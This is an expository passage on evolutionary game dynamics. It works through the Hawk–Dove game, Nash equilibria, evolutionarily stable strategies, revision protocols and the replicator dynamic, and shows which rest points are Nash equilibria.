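# Evolutionary game dynamics and Nash equilibrium: the Smith dynamic, G-function dynamics and their rest points

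## Games, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium in a population

Evolutionary game dynamics are equations for how behaviour spreads through a population whose members affect one another. Each individual uses a strategy whose payoff depends on what everyone else is doing. Strategies with high payoffs become more common, because their users leave more offspring or because other individuals copy them or switch to them. Biologists began the subject in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, and economists took it up to describe large groups of people. In one such equation, the Smith dynamic, people switch to strategies with higher payoffs at a rate proportional to the payoff difference. Ecologists use G-function dynamics to follow a species' numbers and its evolving traits together.

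Much of the theory concerns whether a population that adjusts its behaviour in response to payoffs is at a Nash equilibrium when it stops changing. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody could earn more by doing something else. Whether the population has reached one depends on how individuals adjust, because under some adjustment rules it can stop changing even though some individuals could still do better.

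### Payoffs and population states

A pure strategy is a single course of action, such as "always fight". A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among pure strategies with fixed probabilities, such as "fight with probability 1/3". In a two-player game, the entry Aᵢⱼ of the payoff matrix A is the payoff to a player using strategy i against an opponent using strategy j. The game is symmetric if payoffs depend only on the strategies used, not on who uses them.

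A population state is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of the shares of a population using each pure strategy, which add up to one. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, treats a game in a large population as a function F that assigns each state a list of payoffs, one for each strategy. If individuals meet in pairs at random, a user of strategy i meets a user of strategy j with probability xⱼ. The expected payoff to strategy i is then Fᵢ(x) = Aᵢ₁x₁ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ, or F(x) = Ax in matrix form, where Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to i against j. Payoffs can also be nonlinear. For example, a commuter's payoff from a route is minus the delay on it, and delays rise steeply once a road fills up. The definition of equilibrium below covers both cases.

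### The Hawk–Dove game

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why fights between animals of the same species rarely end in serious injury. Male snakes of many species, for instance, wrestle without using their fangs. Biologists usually answered that restraint was good for the species, but Maynard Smith and Price wanted an explanation in which it benefits the individual animal.

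The Hawk–Dove game is a stripped-down version of their problem, and Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set it out with two pure strategies. A hawk escalates, and stops only when it suffers an injury or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. (Both are the same species; the names stand for behaviours.) Winning is worth V and an injury costs D. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning or getting hurt, so each expects (V − D)/2. A hawk takes V from a dove, who gets nothing, and two doves expect V/2 each. With V = 2 and D = 6 the payoffs to the row player are:

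| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

With only two strategies a single number describes the state. Write x for the share of hawks, so that the state is (x, 1 − x). A hawk expects −2x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 4x, and a dove expects 1 − x. The difference in the hawk's favour is 1 − 3x. When hawks are rare, a hawk mostly meets doves and does better than they do. When hawks are common, it mostly meets other hawks and does worse. The two earn the same at x = 1/3, where each gets 2/3. (Other authors choose other numbers. Sandholm sets Hawk against Hawk at −1, which moves the balance to one half.)

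### Nash equilibrium

A population state is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns at least as much as any other available strategy, including those that nobody uses. John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, had worked with a fixed number of players, each with a mixed strategy of their own. The population version replaces the players by shares. Sandholm also gives it as an inequality: x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

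(y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every population state y.

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. So x·F(x) is the population's average payoff, and y·F(x) is the average payoff a small group would earn at current payoffs if its members played the strategies in proportions y. The inequality means that no such group could earn more than the population average.

It follows that all strategies in use must earn the same payoff. If y is the state in which everyone uses strategy i, the inequality reduces to Fᵢ(x) being no larger than the population average. This holds for every i, so no strategy earns more than the average. Because the average is a weighted mean of the payoffs of the strategies in use, none of these can earn less than the average either. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, therefore states the condition in an equivalent form, in which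 strategies in use earn exactly the average and unused strategies earn no more than the average.

In the Hawk–Dove game, if y is the share of hawks in the alternative state, the left-hand side of the inequality is (y − x)(1 − 3x). At x = 1/3 this is zero for every y, so the condition holds. At x = 1/2 the condition fails because y = 0 gives 1/4, which is positive, so a hawk would gain by switching to dove. The all-dove state fails because y = 1 gives 1, and the all-hawk state fails because y = 0 gives 2. In a single population, the game's only Nash equilibrium is x = 1/3. Every game with continuous payoffs has at least one Nash equilibrium.

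The Nash condition holds payoffs fixed at F(x), because one individual is too small to change the state. An equilibrium therefore need not maximize the average payoff. In the Hawk–Dove game, the average payoff is 1 − 3x², which is highest when there are no hawks. Everyone earns 2/3 at the equilibrium and would earn 1 in an all-dove population, but any dove in that population could earn more by playing hawk.

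### Two readings of a mixed equilibrium

An equilibrium with one third hawks could arise in two ways. Every animal might escalate in a third of its contests, chosen at random, or a third of the animals might always escalate while the others never do. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, calls the first population monomorphic and the second polymorphic. An animal that meets a random opponent has a one-third chance of facing escalation in either population, so its expected payoffs are the same. The same list of numbers can therefore describe a mixed strategy or a population state. However, an observer could tell the populations apart by following a single animal through many contests, and the equations of motion for populations of randomising individuals have extra variables.

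The reading with fixed types goes back to Nash's unpublished dissertation, although for decades hardly anyone knew it. The economist Jörgen Weibull quoted it at the 1994 Nobel seminar, published as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Nash justified his equilibrium in two ways. In the justification that became standard, rational players who know the whole game work out what to expect of each other. In the other, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, players need not know the game or reason about it. Each position in the game has a large population of participants, who meet at random and "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies". Nash assumed that each strategy has a stable average frequency. Participants who have learned the payoffs will use only the best strategies, so the average behaviour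 must be an equilibrium.

The argument assumes that participants learn the payoff of every available strategy, including unused ones. It also assumes that the population's averages have already settled, and Nash gave no equation for how they do so.

### Rest points and stability

An equation of motion for a population gives the rate of change of each strategy's share in every possible state. A rest point is a state at which all these rates are zero. The payoffs alone determine whether a state is a Nash equilibrium, but whether it is a rest point also depends on the equation.

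Suppose a population consists entirely of doves and individuals change their behaviour only by copying others. They can copy only doves, so nothing changes, and the state is a rest point. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a hawk would get a payoff of 2 while a dove gets 1. Weibull generalised this in his contribution to the seminar. If people tend to move towards strategies with above-average payoffs, whether or not anyone currently uses them, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If they only imitate strategies already in use, a rest point must be a Nash equilibrium when every strategy is present, but otherwise it may not be.

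At the same seminar, Reinhard Selten described a similar situation in genetics, from his work with Peter Hammerstein. They compared an evolving population to a streetcar. It may stay a long time at a temporary stop, where the frequencies of the existing genes have settled, until a new mutation sets it moving again. They proved that in a standard model with two genes, only a Nash equilibrium can be the terminal stop, where no mutation can shift the population's behaviour.

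A population at a rest point may leave it after the slightest disturbance. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use the standard terms for this. A rest point is stable if the population stays as close to it as one likes when it starts close enough. It is attracting if every path that starts near enough converges to it. A rest point with both properties is asymptotically stable. In the Hawk–Dove game, hawks earn more than doves below x = 1/3 and less above it. Any smooth equation that raises the share of the higher-earning strategy whenever both are present therefore pushes the population towards 1/3 from either side, making 1/3 asymptotically stable. Under copying, the all-dove state is unstable, because adding a few hawks starts the population moving away from it.

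### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price approached stability without any equation of motion. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable, or an ESS, if a population that uses it cannot be invaded by a rare alternative. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J,

1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I), and
2. if E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) > E(J, J).

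Condition 1 makes I a Nash equilibrium, because no alternative does better against it. Condition 2 deals with ties. Suppose that a small fraction ε of the population uses J. The advantage of I over J is then

(1 − ε)[E(I, I) − E(J, I)] + ε[E(I, J) − E(J, J)].

When ε is small, the first bracket determines the sign of the expression, unless it is zero, in which case the second does. Maynard Smith and Price had genetic drift in mind here. A mutant that ties with the resident strategy can become more common by drift until mutants often meet each other, and the resident must then do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

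Payoff ties are unavoidable at a mixed equilibrium. Let I be "escalate with probability 1/3" in the running game. Hawks, doves and any mixture of the two all earn 2/3 against I, so condition 1 holds with equality for every J. If J escalates with probability p, the difference in condition 2 is (1/3 − p)(1 − 3p) = 3(1/3 − p)², which is positive for every p other than 1/3, so I is an ESS. Against a pure hawk, for example, I earns −2/3 while a second hawk earns −2. Neither pure strategy is an ESS, since a dove does better than a hawk against a hawk (0 versus −2) and a hawk does better than a dove against a dove (2 versus 1).

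Maynard Smith and Price overlooked condition 2 when they concluded, from simulated contests among five strategies, that "Retaliator" was an ESS. Retaliator uses dangerous tactics only in reply to an attack, and "Mouse" never uses them. Neither ever starts a dangerous fight, so each earns 29.0 against itself and against the other, and the strict inequality in condition 2 fails. Selection therefore does not remove mice from a population of retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price themselves calculated that once mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, a strategy that makes occasional trial attacks replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

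With two pure strategies, an ESS is the same thing as an asymptotically stable state under any equation of motion in which a strategy gains share exactly when it earns more than the other, as Cressman and Apaloo (2016) explain in *Evolutionary Game Theory*. With three or more, the two can differ. Maynard Smith and Parker suspected in 1976 that the ESS conditions were neither necessary nor sufficient for stability when only pure strategies breed true. They were right about necessity but wrong about sufficiency, at least for the replicator dynamic, in which each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that every ESS is asymptotically stable under this dynamic, but so are some states that are not ESSs.

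### One population or two

Members of a single population draw their opponents from the same pool, so both sides of every contest have the same mix of strategies. One population playing a symmetric game can therefore represent only symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy. The Hawk–Dove game between two separate players has two more equilibria, in which one player always escalates and the other always gives way. Neither gains by switching, since the hawk would earn 1 instead of 2 and the dove would earn −2 instead of 0.

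A model with two populations can represent the equilibria in which one player escalates and the other backs down. Suppose members of the first population meet only members of the second, and let x and y be the shares of hawks in each. Hawks do better than doves in the first population when y is below 1/3, and in the second when x is below 1/3. The state x = y = 1/3 is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is now unstable. If x rises a little above 1/3, hawks do worse than doves in the second population, so y falls. Hawks then do better in the first population, and x rises further, until the first population is all hawks and the second all doves.

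Something similar happens inside one population once animals can tell roles apart, such as owner and intruder. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the mixed strategy then stops being an ESS, even if the role affects neither the payoffs nor the chance of winning. Two ESSs replace it: "escalate if owner, retreat if intruder" and the reverse. In the running game, an animal that follows the first rule and is owner half the time earns 2/3 against the mixed strategy, the same as the mixed strategy earns against itself. Against another animal following the same rule, it earns 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, an average of 1, whereas the mixed strategy earns only 1/3. The mixed strategy therefore fails condition 2, and the rule can spread.

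People in a laboratory behave in much the same way. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had players earn payoffs continuously from a Hawk–Dove game over periods of 120 seconds. Play converged closely to the symmetric mixed equilibrium under one-population matching, but moved clearly towards one of the unequal pure equilibria when the same players faced the same payoffs in two populations. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*, model an intermediate case in which individuals interact both within and between groups, and a parameter k sets the balance. Under the replicator dynamic, their model has a bifurcation, a value of k at which its long-run behaviour changes qualitatively.

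## From payoffs to an equation for how behaviour changes

The Nash and ESS conditions depend only on a game's payoffs. An equation for how behaviour changes also needs an account of how those payoffs affect what individuals do or which individuals exist. Modellers have three main ways to describe this effect.

### Three routes from payoffs to change

Biologists usually treat payoffs as birth rates. Each individual has a fixed strategy, which its offspring inherit, and individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring. Nobody chooses a strategy or needs to know anything about the game. The share of the population using each strategy changes only because some types multiply faster than others, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused until a mutant introduces it.

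Payoffs can instead determine how often people switch strategies. The same individuals stay in the population and occasionally reconsider their strategies, so the model has to specify what they notice about payoffs and how they react. In *Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2005) recounts that economists who took up the subject in the late 1980s at first kept the biologists' preprogrammed individuals and later turned to explicit models of choice.

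When strategies vary continuously, as body size does, payoffs can enter the equation as the slope of a fitness function. Offspring differ slightly from their parents, those that differ in the direction of increasing fitness do better, and the typical trait shifts in that direction.

The rest of this section follows the switching route, which can also represent births and deaths.

### Revision opportunities and switch rates

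Sandholm's models of switching assume inertia and myopia. Inertia means people reconsider their strategy only occasionally. Myopia means they respond to current conditions without forecasting what others will do next. The assumptions support each other, because a strategy that has a high payoff today will probably have a high payoff tomorrow if few people switch in between.

In the mathematical model, each of N people has a random alarm clock. In any short time interval dt, each clock rings with probability R dt, however long ago it last rang. The clocks ring independently, each R times per unit of time on average. When a clock rings, its owner gets a chance to switch.

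A revision protocol gives, for each pair of strategies i and j, a conditional switch rate ρᵢⱼ from i to j, which can depend on current payoffs and shares. When the clock rings for a user of i, the user switches to each other strategy j with probability ρᵢⱼ/R and otherwise stays with i. R has to be large enough that these probabilities never add up to more than one.

### The mean dynamic for two strategies

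In a population of N people playing the Hawk–Dove game, a share x are hawks. A hawk switches to dove at rate ρ(H→D), and a dove switches to hawk at rate ρ(D→H).

1. There are Nx hawks, so during a short interval dt their clocks ring about NxR dt times.
2. Each ring turns a hawk into a dove with probability ρ(H→D)/R. The expected number of hawks who become doves is therefore Nxρ(H→D) dt. The clock rate R has cancelled.
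3. By the same reasoning, N(1 − x)ρ(D→H) dt doves become hawks.
4. Subtracting the departures from the arrivals gives the expected change in the number of hawks. Dividing by N and dt gives the rate of change of their share, written ẋ:

ẋ = (1 − x)ρ(D→H) − xρ(H→D).

This is the mean dynamic, which equals inflow minus outflow. A real population moves in small random steps around it, but over any fixed period the deviations become negligible as N grows.

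Suppose, for example, that people copy others out of dissatisfaction. When a person's clock rings, they look at a randomly chosen person and copy that person's strategy, and they do so more readily when their own payoff is lower. In a simple version, the switching rates are ρ(H→D) = (1 − x)(2 − F_H) and ρ(D→H) = x(2 − F_D), where F_H = 2 − 4x and F_D = 1 − x are the payoffs to hawks and doves. At x = 1/2, a hawk switches at rate 1 and a dove at rate 3/4. The outflow from hawks is then 1/2 and the inflow 3/8, so the share of hawks falls at rate 1/8. For any x, the equation simplifies to ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x), which is zero at the Nash equilibrium x = 1/3 and when everyone is a dove or everyone is a hawk.

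### Any number of strategies

With n strategies, the same bookkeeping applies to each of them:

ẋᵢ = (x₁ρ₁ᵢ + … + xₙρₙᵢ) − xᵢ(ρᵢ₁ + … + ρᵢₙ).

The first bracket is the flow of people into strategy i from every other strategy, and the subtracted term is the flow out. (The terms for "switching" from i to i cancel.) Everyone who leaves one strategy arrives at another, so the rates of change add up to zero and the shares still add up to one. A share at zero cannot fall further because nobody is left to leave. The shares therefore always describe a possible population.

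The formula also covers reproduction. Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* describes a version that goes back to the statistician Patrick Moran, in which the individual whose clock rings dies and a newborn takes its place. The newborn uses strategy j with probability proportional to xⱼFⱼ, the share of j-users multiplied by their payoff. Payoffs must be positive for these to be valid probabilities, so in the Hawk–Dove game one could add 3 to every payoff. At x = 1/2, hawks then earn 3 and doves 3.5, and a newborn is a hawk with probability 6/13. That is slightly below one half, so the share of hawks falls, as it does when people copy one another.

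### What people need to know

Protocols differ in how much information they require. In the table below, [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, F̄ is the population's average payoff, and K is a constant large enough that no rate is negative.

| What a person does when the clock rings | Switch rate ρᵢⱼ | Payoffs the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a random person, more readily the lower their own payoff | xⱼ(K − Fᵢ) | Their own |
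| Copies a random person, more readily the higher that person's payoff | xⱼ(K + Fⱼ) | The other person's |
| Copies a random person who earns more, in proportion to the difference | xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ | Both |
| Switches to whichever strategy pays most | 1 if j pays most, otherwise 0 | Those of all strategies |
| Considers a strategy and adopts it if it pays more than the average | [Fⱼ − F̄]₊ | That strategy's and the population average |

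The factor xⱼ in the copying rules is the chance that a randomly chosen person uses strategy j, so people can follow these rules without knowing the shares.

To calculate the population's average payoff, a person would need to know the payoff and share of every strategy. Sandholm considers this too demanding for typical applications, in which nobody publishes the average. Some protocols require even more, because people must know the payoff functions well enough to work out what strategies would earn in states that have not occurred. Under the protocol behind the Smith dynamic, a person needs to know only the payoffs of their current strategy and one alternative.

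All three copying rules lead to the same mean dynamic, the replicator dynamic. With two strategies, K appears in both the inflow and the outflow and cancels, leaving x(1 − x)(F_H − F_D) for each rule. The textbook chapter *Agent-based models vs ODE models* lists six models of individual behaviour that share this equation, apart from a constant that sets the speed. Records of the shares alone are therefore not enough to identify which of these rules people follow.

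### Why continuity matters

Modellers usually require the switch rates to be Lipschitz continuous in payoffs and shares, meaning that any change in these changes the rates by at most a fixed multiple of that change. If payoffs are Lipschitz continuous too, the mean dynamic has exactly one path forward from each starting state. The basic form of the theorem that links the mean dynamic to large finite populations also relies on Lipschitz continuity.

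It is also plausible that people's behaviour responds continuously to payoffs. Consider the rule "switch to whichever strategy pays most" near the Hawk–Dove equilibrium. When 33.3 per cent of the population are hawks, playing hawk pays 0.001 more than playing dove, so everyone whose clock rings chooses hawk. At 33.4 per cent, playing dove pays 0.002 more, so they all choose dove. To follow this rule, people would have to detect differences of a few thousandths in payoffs of about two thirds. Under a continuous rule, a difference that small hardly affects the switch rates, so misjudging it has little effect on behaviour.

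### Nash stationarity and positive correlation

Two conditions relate changes in a population's behaviour to its members' incentives. V(x) denotes the list of rates of change (ẋ₁, …, ẋₙ) at state x.

- **Nash stationarity:** V(x) = 0 exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium, in every game.
- **Positive correlation:** whenever V(x) is not zero, V(x)·F(x) > 0.

The rates of change sum to zero, so V(x)·F(x) equals n times the covariance between the strategies' rates of change and their payoffs, which is why the condition is called "positive correlation". With two strategies, it means that the share of the strategy with the higher payoff must rise whenever the state changes. With three or more, the condition is much weaker. If three strategies have payoffs 3, 2 and −5 and their shares change at rates −1, +3 and −2, the inner product is 13, so the condition holds even though the best strategy's share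 is falling.

Nash stationarity means that the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. Positive correlation is enough to prove one direction, that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Sandholm gives a geometric proof, which also works with the inequality that defines equilibrium. Let x be a Nash equilibrium, so that (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every population state y. Let y = x + hV(x), where h is a small positive number. This y is a population state because the entries of V(x) add up to zero and no share that is already zero can fall. The inequality then gives hV(x)·F(x) ≤ 0, so V(x)·F(x) ≤ 0. If V(x) were not zero, positive correlation would make this product positive. So V(x) = 0, and x is a rest point.

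A seemingly harmless copying rule shows what can happen without positive correlation. Suppose that people judge by a single contest. Someone whose clock rings compares the payoff from one contest of their own with a random person's payoff from one contest, and copies that person if they earned more. In the Hawk–Dove game a hawk who met a dove earned 2, more than any dove can earn, while a hawk who met a hawk earned −2, less than any dove. A dove therefore switches if the person observed is a hawk who met a dove, which has probability x(1 − x). A hawk switches if they themselves met a hawk and the person observed is a dove, which also has probability x(1 − x). With a clock rate of 1, the mean dynamic is

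ẋ = (1 − x)·x(1 − x) − x·x(1 − x) = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The population comes to rest at x = 1/2, where hawks earn 0 and doves earn 1/2. At the Nash equilibrium, x = 1/3, the share of hawks is still growing, so the population moves away from it. Between 1/3 and 1/2, hawks earn less than doves but their share still grows, so positive correlation fails.

The textbook chapter *Analysis of these models* derives the same equation for a Hawk–Dove game with different payoffs, where one half happens to be the Nash share of hawks. The equations agree because the rule uses only the ranking of the four payoffs, which is the same in both games. This is why the definition of Nash stationarity has to cover every game. *Mean Dynamics*, another chapter of the same textbook, shows that if people copied with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, the gains and losses from single contests would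 average out, and the equation would be the same as for expected payoffs.

Critics of evolutionary models object that the choice of protocol is arbitrary. Sandholm accepts that this is partly true, but replies that qualitatively similar protocols lead to similar behaviour in the population as a whole. The single-contest rule suggests that care is needed over what counts as similar. Copying someone who earned more leads the population to 1/3 if people compare expected payoffs, but to 1/2 if they compare payoffs from single contests.

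### Why rest points need not be equilibria

Positive correlation does not imply that every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, because it restricts only states at which the population is changing. If nobody ever switches strategy, for example, positive correlation holds trivially and every state of every game is a rest point.

Copying is a more realistic example. Under the equation ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x), the inner product of motion and payoffs is ẋ(F_H − F_D) = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x)². This is positive wherever the state moves, so positive correlation holds in this game. However, the all-dove state is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium.

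Ruling out such states requires the further assumption that, under the protocol, whenever some people could do better, enough of them switch for the shares to change. *Finite composite games* (Sorin and Wan, 2015) examines six standard dynamics, all of which satisfy positive correlation. For five of them, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. For the replicator dynamic, this is guaranteed only among states in which every strategy is in use.

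### Switching at a rest point

At a rest point individuals can keep switching strategies, but the expected flows between strategies cancel. In a population of 2,700 people who copy out of dissatisfaction, the Hawk–Dove equilibrium has 900 hawks and 1,800 doves, and everyone earns 2/3. Each hawk switches to dove at rate 8/9 and each dove to hawk at rate 4/9, so about 800 people switch in each direction per unit of time. On average, a person spends 9/8 time units as a hawk before switching and 9/4 as a dove before switching back, and so is a hawk one third of the time over a long period.

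If the same people copied only those who earn more than they do, nobody would switch at the equilibrium, because everyone earns the same there. Both cases have the same mean dynamic.

In a finite population, ongoing switching also makes the shares fluctuate. *Analysis of these models* describes a simulated Hawk–Dove population that starts at its balance of ten hawks and ten doves and keeps fluctuating around it.

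### How much depends on the clocks

How sensitive an equilibrium is to the timing of revisions also depends on whether people keep switching there. So far all clocks have run at the same speed, but suppose hawks now reconsider twice as often as doves. Under the dissatisfaction rule, the outflow from hawk doubles and the equation becomes ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 7x). The population now rests at one seventh hawks, where a hawk earns 10/7 and a dove only 6/7. If people copy only those who earn more, the equilibrium stays at 1/3, because hawks and doves earn the same there and nobody switches, however often they reconsider.

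The same reasoning applies to pairwise comparison protocols, such as the Smith protocol. Under these, people consider strategies directly, without copying anyone, and switch only to those with a higher payoff than their current one. *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates* (2021) shows that these protocols keep Nash stationarity when the rate at which people revise their strategy depends on the one they are using.

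The standard revision clock is memoryless, so the shares of people using each strategy are enough to predict what happens next. They are not enough when the chance of revising depends on the time since the last revision. For example, a driver cannot choose a new route in the middle of a journey, and several studies of road traffic find that travel times are well described by Erlang distributions, which give the total duration of several random stages in a row. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (Kara, Martins and Arcak, 2022) therefore divides each strategy into m stages that a person must complete before revising. The model tracks the share of people at every stage of every strategy, which turns n equations into nm. Under pairwise comparison protocols, the rest points are still the Nash equilibria, with the users of each strategy spread evenly over its stages.

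## Reproduction and imitation: the replicator dynamic

When people copy one another in the Hawk–Dove game, the share of hawks, x, can follow the equation ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x). Births lead to the same equation, which is how biologists first derived it. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied an equation of motion to find out whether a population near an ESS would move towards it. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it the replicator equation in 1983. It remains the most widely used equation in the field, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*.

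### Derivation from births

Suppose that each individual uses one pure strategy for life and that its offspring inherit it. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals using strategy i, and N the size of the whole population. Each type grows at a rate equal to a baseline b plus its payoff:

ṅᵢ = nᵢ(b + Fᵢ).

The baseline covers everything outside the game, such as food and disease, and is the same for all types. Adding up the types shows that the whole population grows at rate b + F̄, where F̄ is the average payoff. The share of type i is xᵢ = nᵢ/N, and the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom. So xᵢ grows at rate (b + Fᵢ) − (b + F̄), the baseline cancels, and

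ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

This is the replicator dynamic. With only hawks and doves, a hawk's payoff exceeds the average by (1 − x)(F_H − F_D) = (1 − x)(1 − 3x), so ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x). For example, if there are 1,000 hawks and 1,000 doves and b = 0, hawks earn 0 and doves earn 1/2. After 0.01 time units there are 1,000 hawks and about 1,005 doves, so the share of hawks has fallen by about 0.00125. This matches the rate of −1/8 that the equation gives at x = 1/2.

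The baseline cancels only because all types share it. If hawks had a baseline 0.3 higher than doves, the balance would move from 1/3 to 13/30, or about 43 per cent hawks. Adding 0.3 to both of the hawk's payoffs would repair the model in this case. Tarnita and Traulsen study a harder case, in which payoffs depend on the numbers of each type, not just their shares. This is how the Lotka–Volterra equations, ecologists' standard equations for interacting species, work. Each additional neighbour changes an individual's growth rate by a fixed amount, so the game matters more in a large population, while a difference in baselines matters equally at every size. Unless the population grows without limit, the shares then depend on total numbers, and no equation in the shares alone can describe them. Tarnita and Traulsen show that baseline differences can reverse familiar predictions. In a Prisoner's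 Dilemma, defectors always earn more than cooperators, although everyone would do better if all cooperated. The replicator dynamic drives cooperators extinct, but cooperators with a high enough baseline can persist alongside defectors.

If generations do not overlap, the share of type i in the next generation is xᵢ(1 + b + Fᵢ)/(1 + b + F̄). The rest points are the same as with continuous births, but a population can overshoot them. Taylor and Jonker give a three-strategy game in which an ESS attracts nearby populations when births are continuous but not when generations are separate.

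### Derivation from imitation

Now suppose that nobody is born or dies, and that people copy only those who earn more, at a rate proportional to the difference. The switch rate from strategy i to strategy j is ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊, where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero.

Consider the traffic between two strategies i and j. People move from j to i at rate xⱼxᵢ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ and from i to j at rate xᵢxⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. One of these is always zero, because people move only towards the higher payoff. Whichever it is, the net flow into i is xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ). Adding up the flows from all strategies j gives

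ẋᵢ = xᵢ[x₁(Fᵢ − F₁) + … + xₙ(Fᵢ − Fₙ)] = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄),

because the shares add up to one. At x = 1/2 in the Hawk–Dove game, a hawk meets a dove half the time and sees a payoff 1/2 higher, so hawks switch at rate 1/4. Half the population are hawks, which makes the flow 1/8, and no doves switch.

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gives a reason to copy others in proportion to the gain in payoff. In the model, people choose repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs. Each person sees the latest action and payoff of one other person and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds attached to each action. All such rules are copying rules, and the best is to copy a more successful person with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

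The simpler rule "copy anyone who did better" fails Schlag's test. Suppose that action A always pays 1, while action B pays 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise, so B pays 2 on average. When an A-user and a B-user compare payoffs, the A-user has done better with probability 0.8. Under the simple rule, the B-user therefore switches with probability 0.8 and the A-user with probability 0.2, so the net flow is towards the worse action. If people instead copy someone who did better with a probability of one tenth of the payoff difference, the A-user switches with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the B-user with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the net flow is towards B.

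Schlag's guarantee applies to actions whose payoffs do not depend on how many people choose them. In a Hawk–Dove population that starts with a few hawks, everyone who switches moves to a strategy with a higher current payoff, yet the average payoff falls from nearly 1 to 2/3.

In a large population, proportional copying approximates the replicator dynamic over a limited number of rounds. Schlag also shows that most people very probably end up with the best of the actions in use at the start. The restriction to actions already in use gives the replicator dynamic its extra rest points.

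### Rest points as restricted equilibria

The rate xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) is zero if nobody uses strategy i or if i earns the average. A state is therefore a rest point when all the strategies in use earn the same. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused strategy earns more than those in use. Sandholm calls the rest points restricted equilibria because each is a Nash equilibrium of the game without the strategies unused at that point.

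The rest points of the Hawk–Dove equation are the Nash equilibrium, x = 1/3, and the all-dove and all-hawk states. The last two are equilibria only of the restricted games, in which players can use only the strategy already present. A few hawks entering an all-dove population would earn 2 while the doves earned 1, and a few doves entering an all-hawk population would earn 0 while the hawks earned −2.

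More generally, let a and b be the payoffs to strategy 1 against strategies 1 and 2, and c and d the payoffs to strategy 2 against them. *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control* (2024) gives the mixed rest point as x* = (d − b)/(a + d − b − c), which lies strictly between 0 and 1 if a > c and d > b, or if both inequalities are reversed. Both are reversed in the Hawk–Dove game, where x* = 1/3. With more strategies, there is usually at most one rest point for each set of strategies in use. A game with three strategies can then have up to seven rest points, and a game with ten up to 1,023. The states in which everyone plays the same strategy are always rest points.

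Other copying rules have the same rest points. *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"* (Sandholm, 2013) proves this using only two properties: unused strategies stay unused, and strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates. At a rest point, every strategy in use has a growth rate of zero, so all of them must have the same payoff. Conversely, if all strategies in use have the same payoff, they grow at the same rate, and that rate is zero because the shares add up to one. The rule of comparing single contests, which leads the population to one half hawks, lacks the second property.

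A population near the all-dove state may take a long time to leave it. While hawks are rare, the equation is close to ẋ = x, so their share multiplies by about 2.7 per unit of time. If one animal in a million is a hawk, the exact solution shows that hawks need about 9.3 time units to reach 1 per cent of the population and about 12 to reach 10 per cent. They then take only another 3.9 to reach 30 per cent. An early observer could easily mistake the nearly all-dove population for one at equilibrium.

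### The folk theorem

A set of results that Hofbauer and Sigmund call the "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory" connects the replicator dynamic to Nash equilibrium. In these results, a path is interior if every strategy is present along it, and a Nash equilibrium is strict if everyone uses the same strategy and any other strategy would earn less.

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every rest point at which all strategies are present is a Nash equilibrium.
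3. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
4. If an interior path converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
5. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Statements 1 and 2 follow from the description of rest points. At a Nash equilibrium, all strategies in use earn the same, so nothing changes. If all strategies are present and earn the same, there is no unused strategy that could earn more, so the state is a Nash equilibrium.

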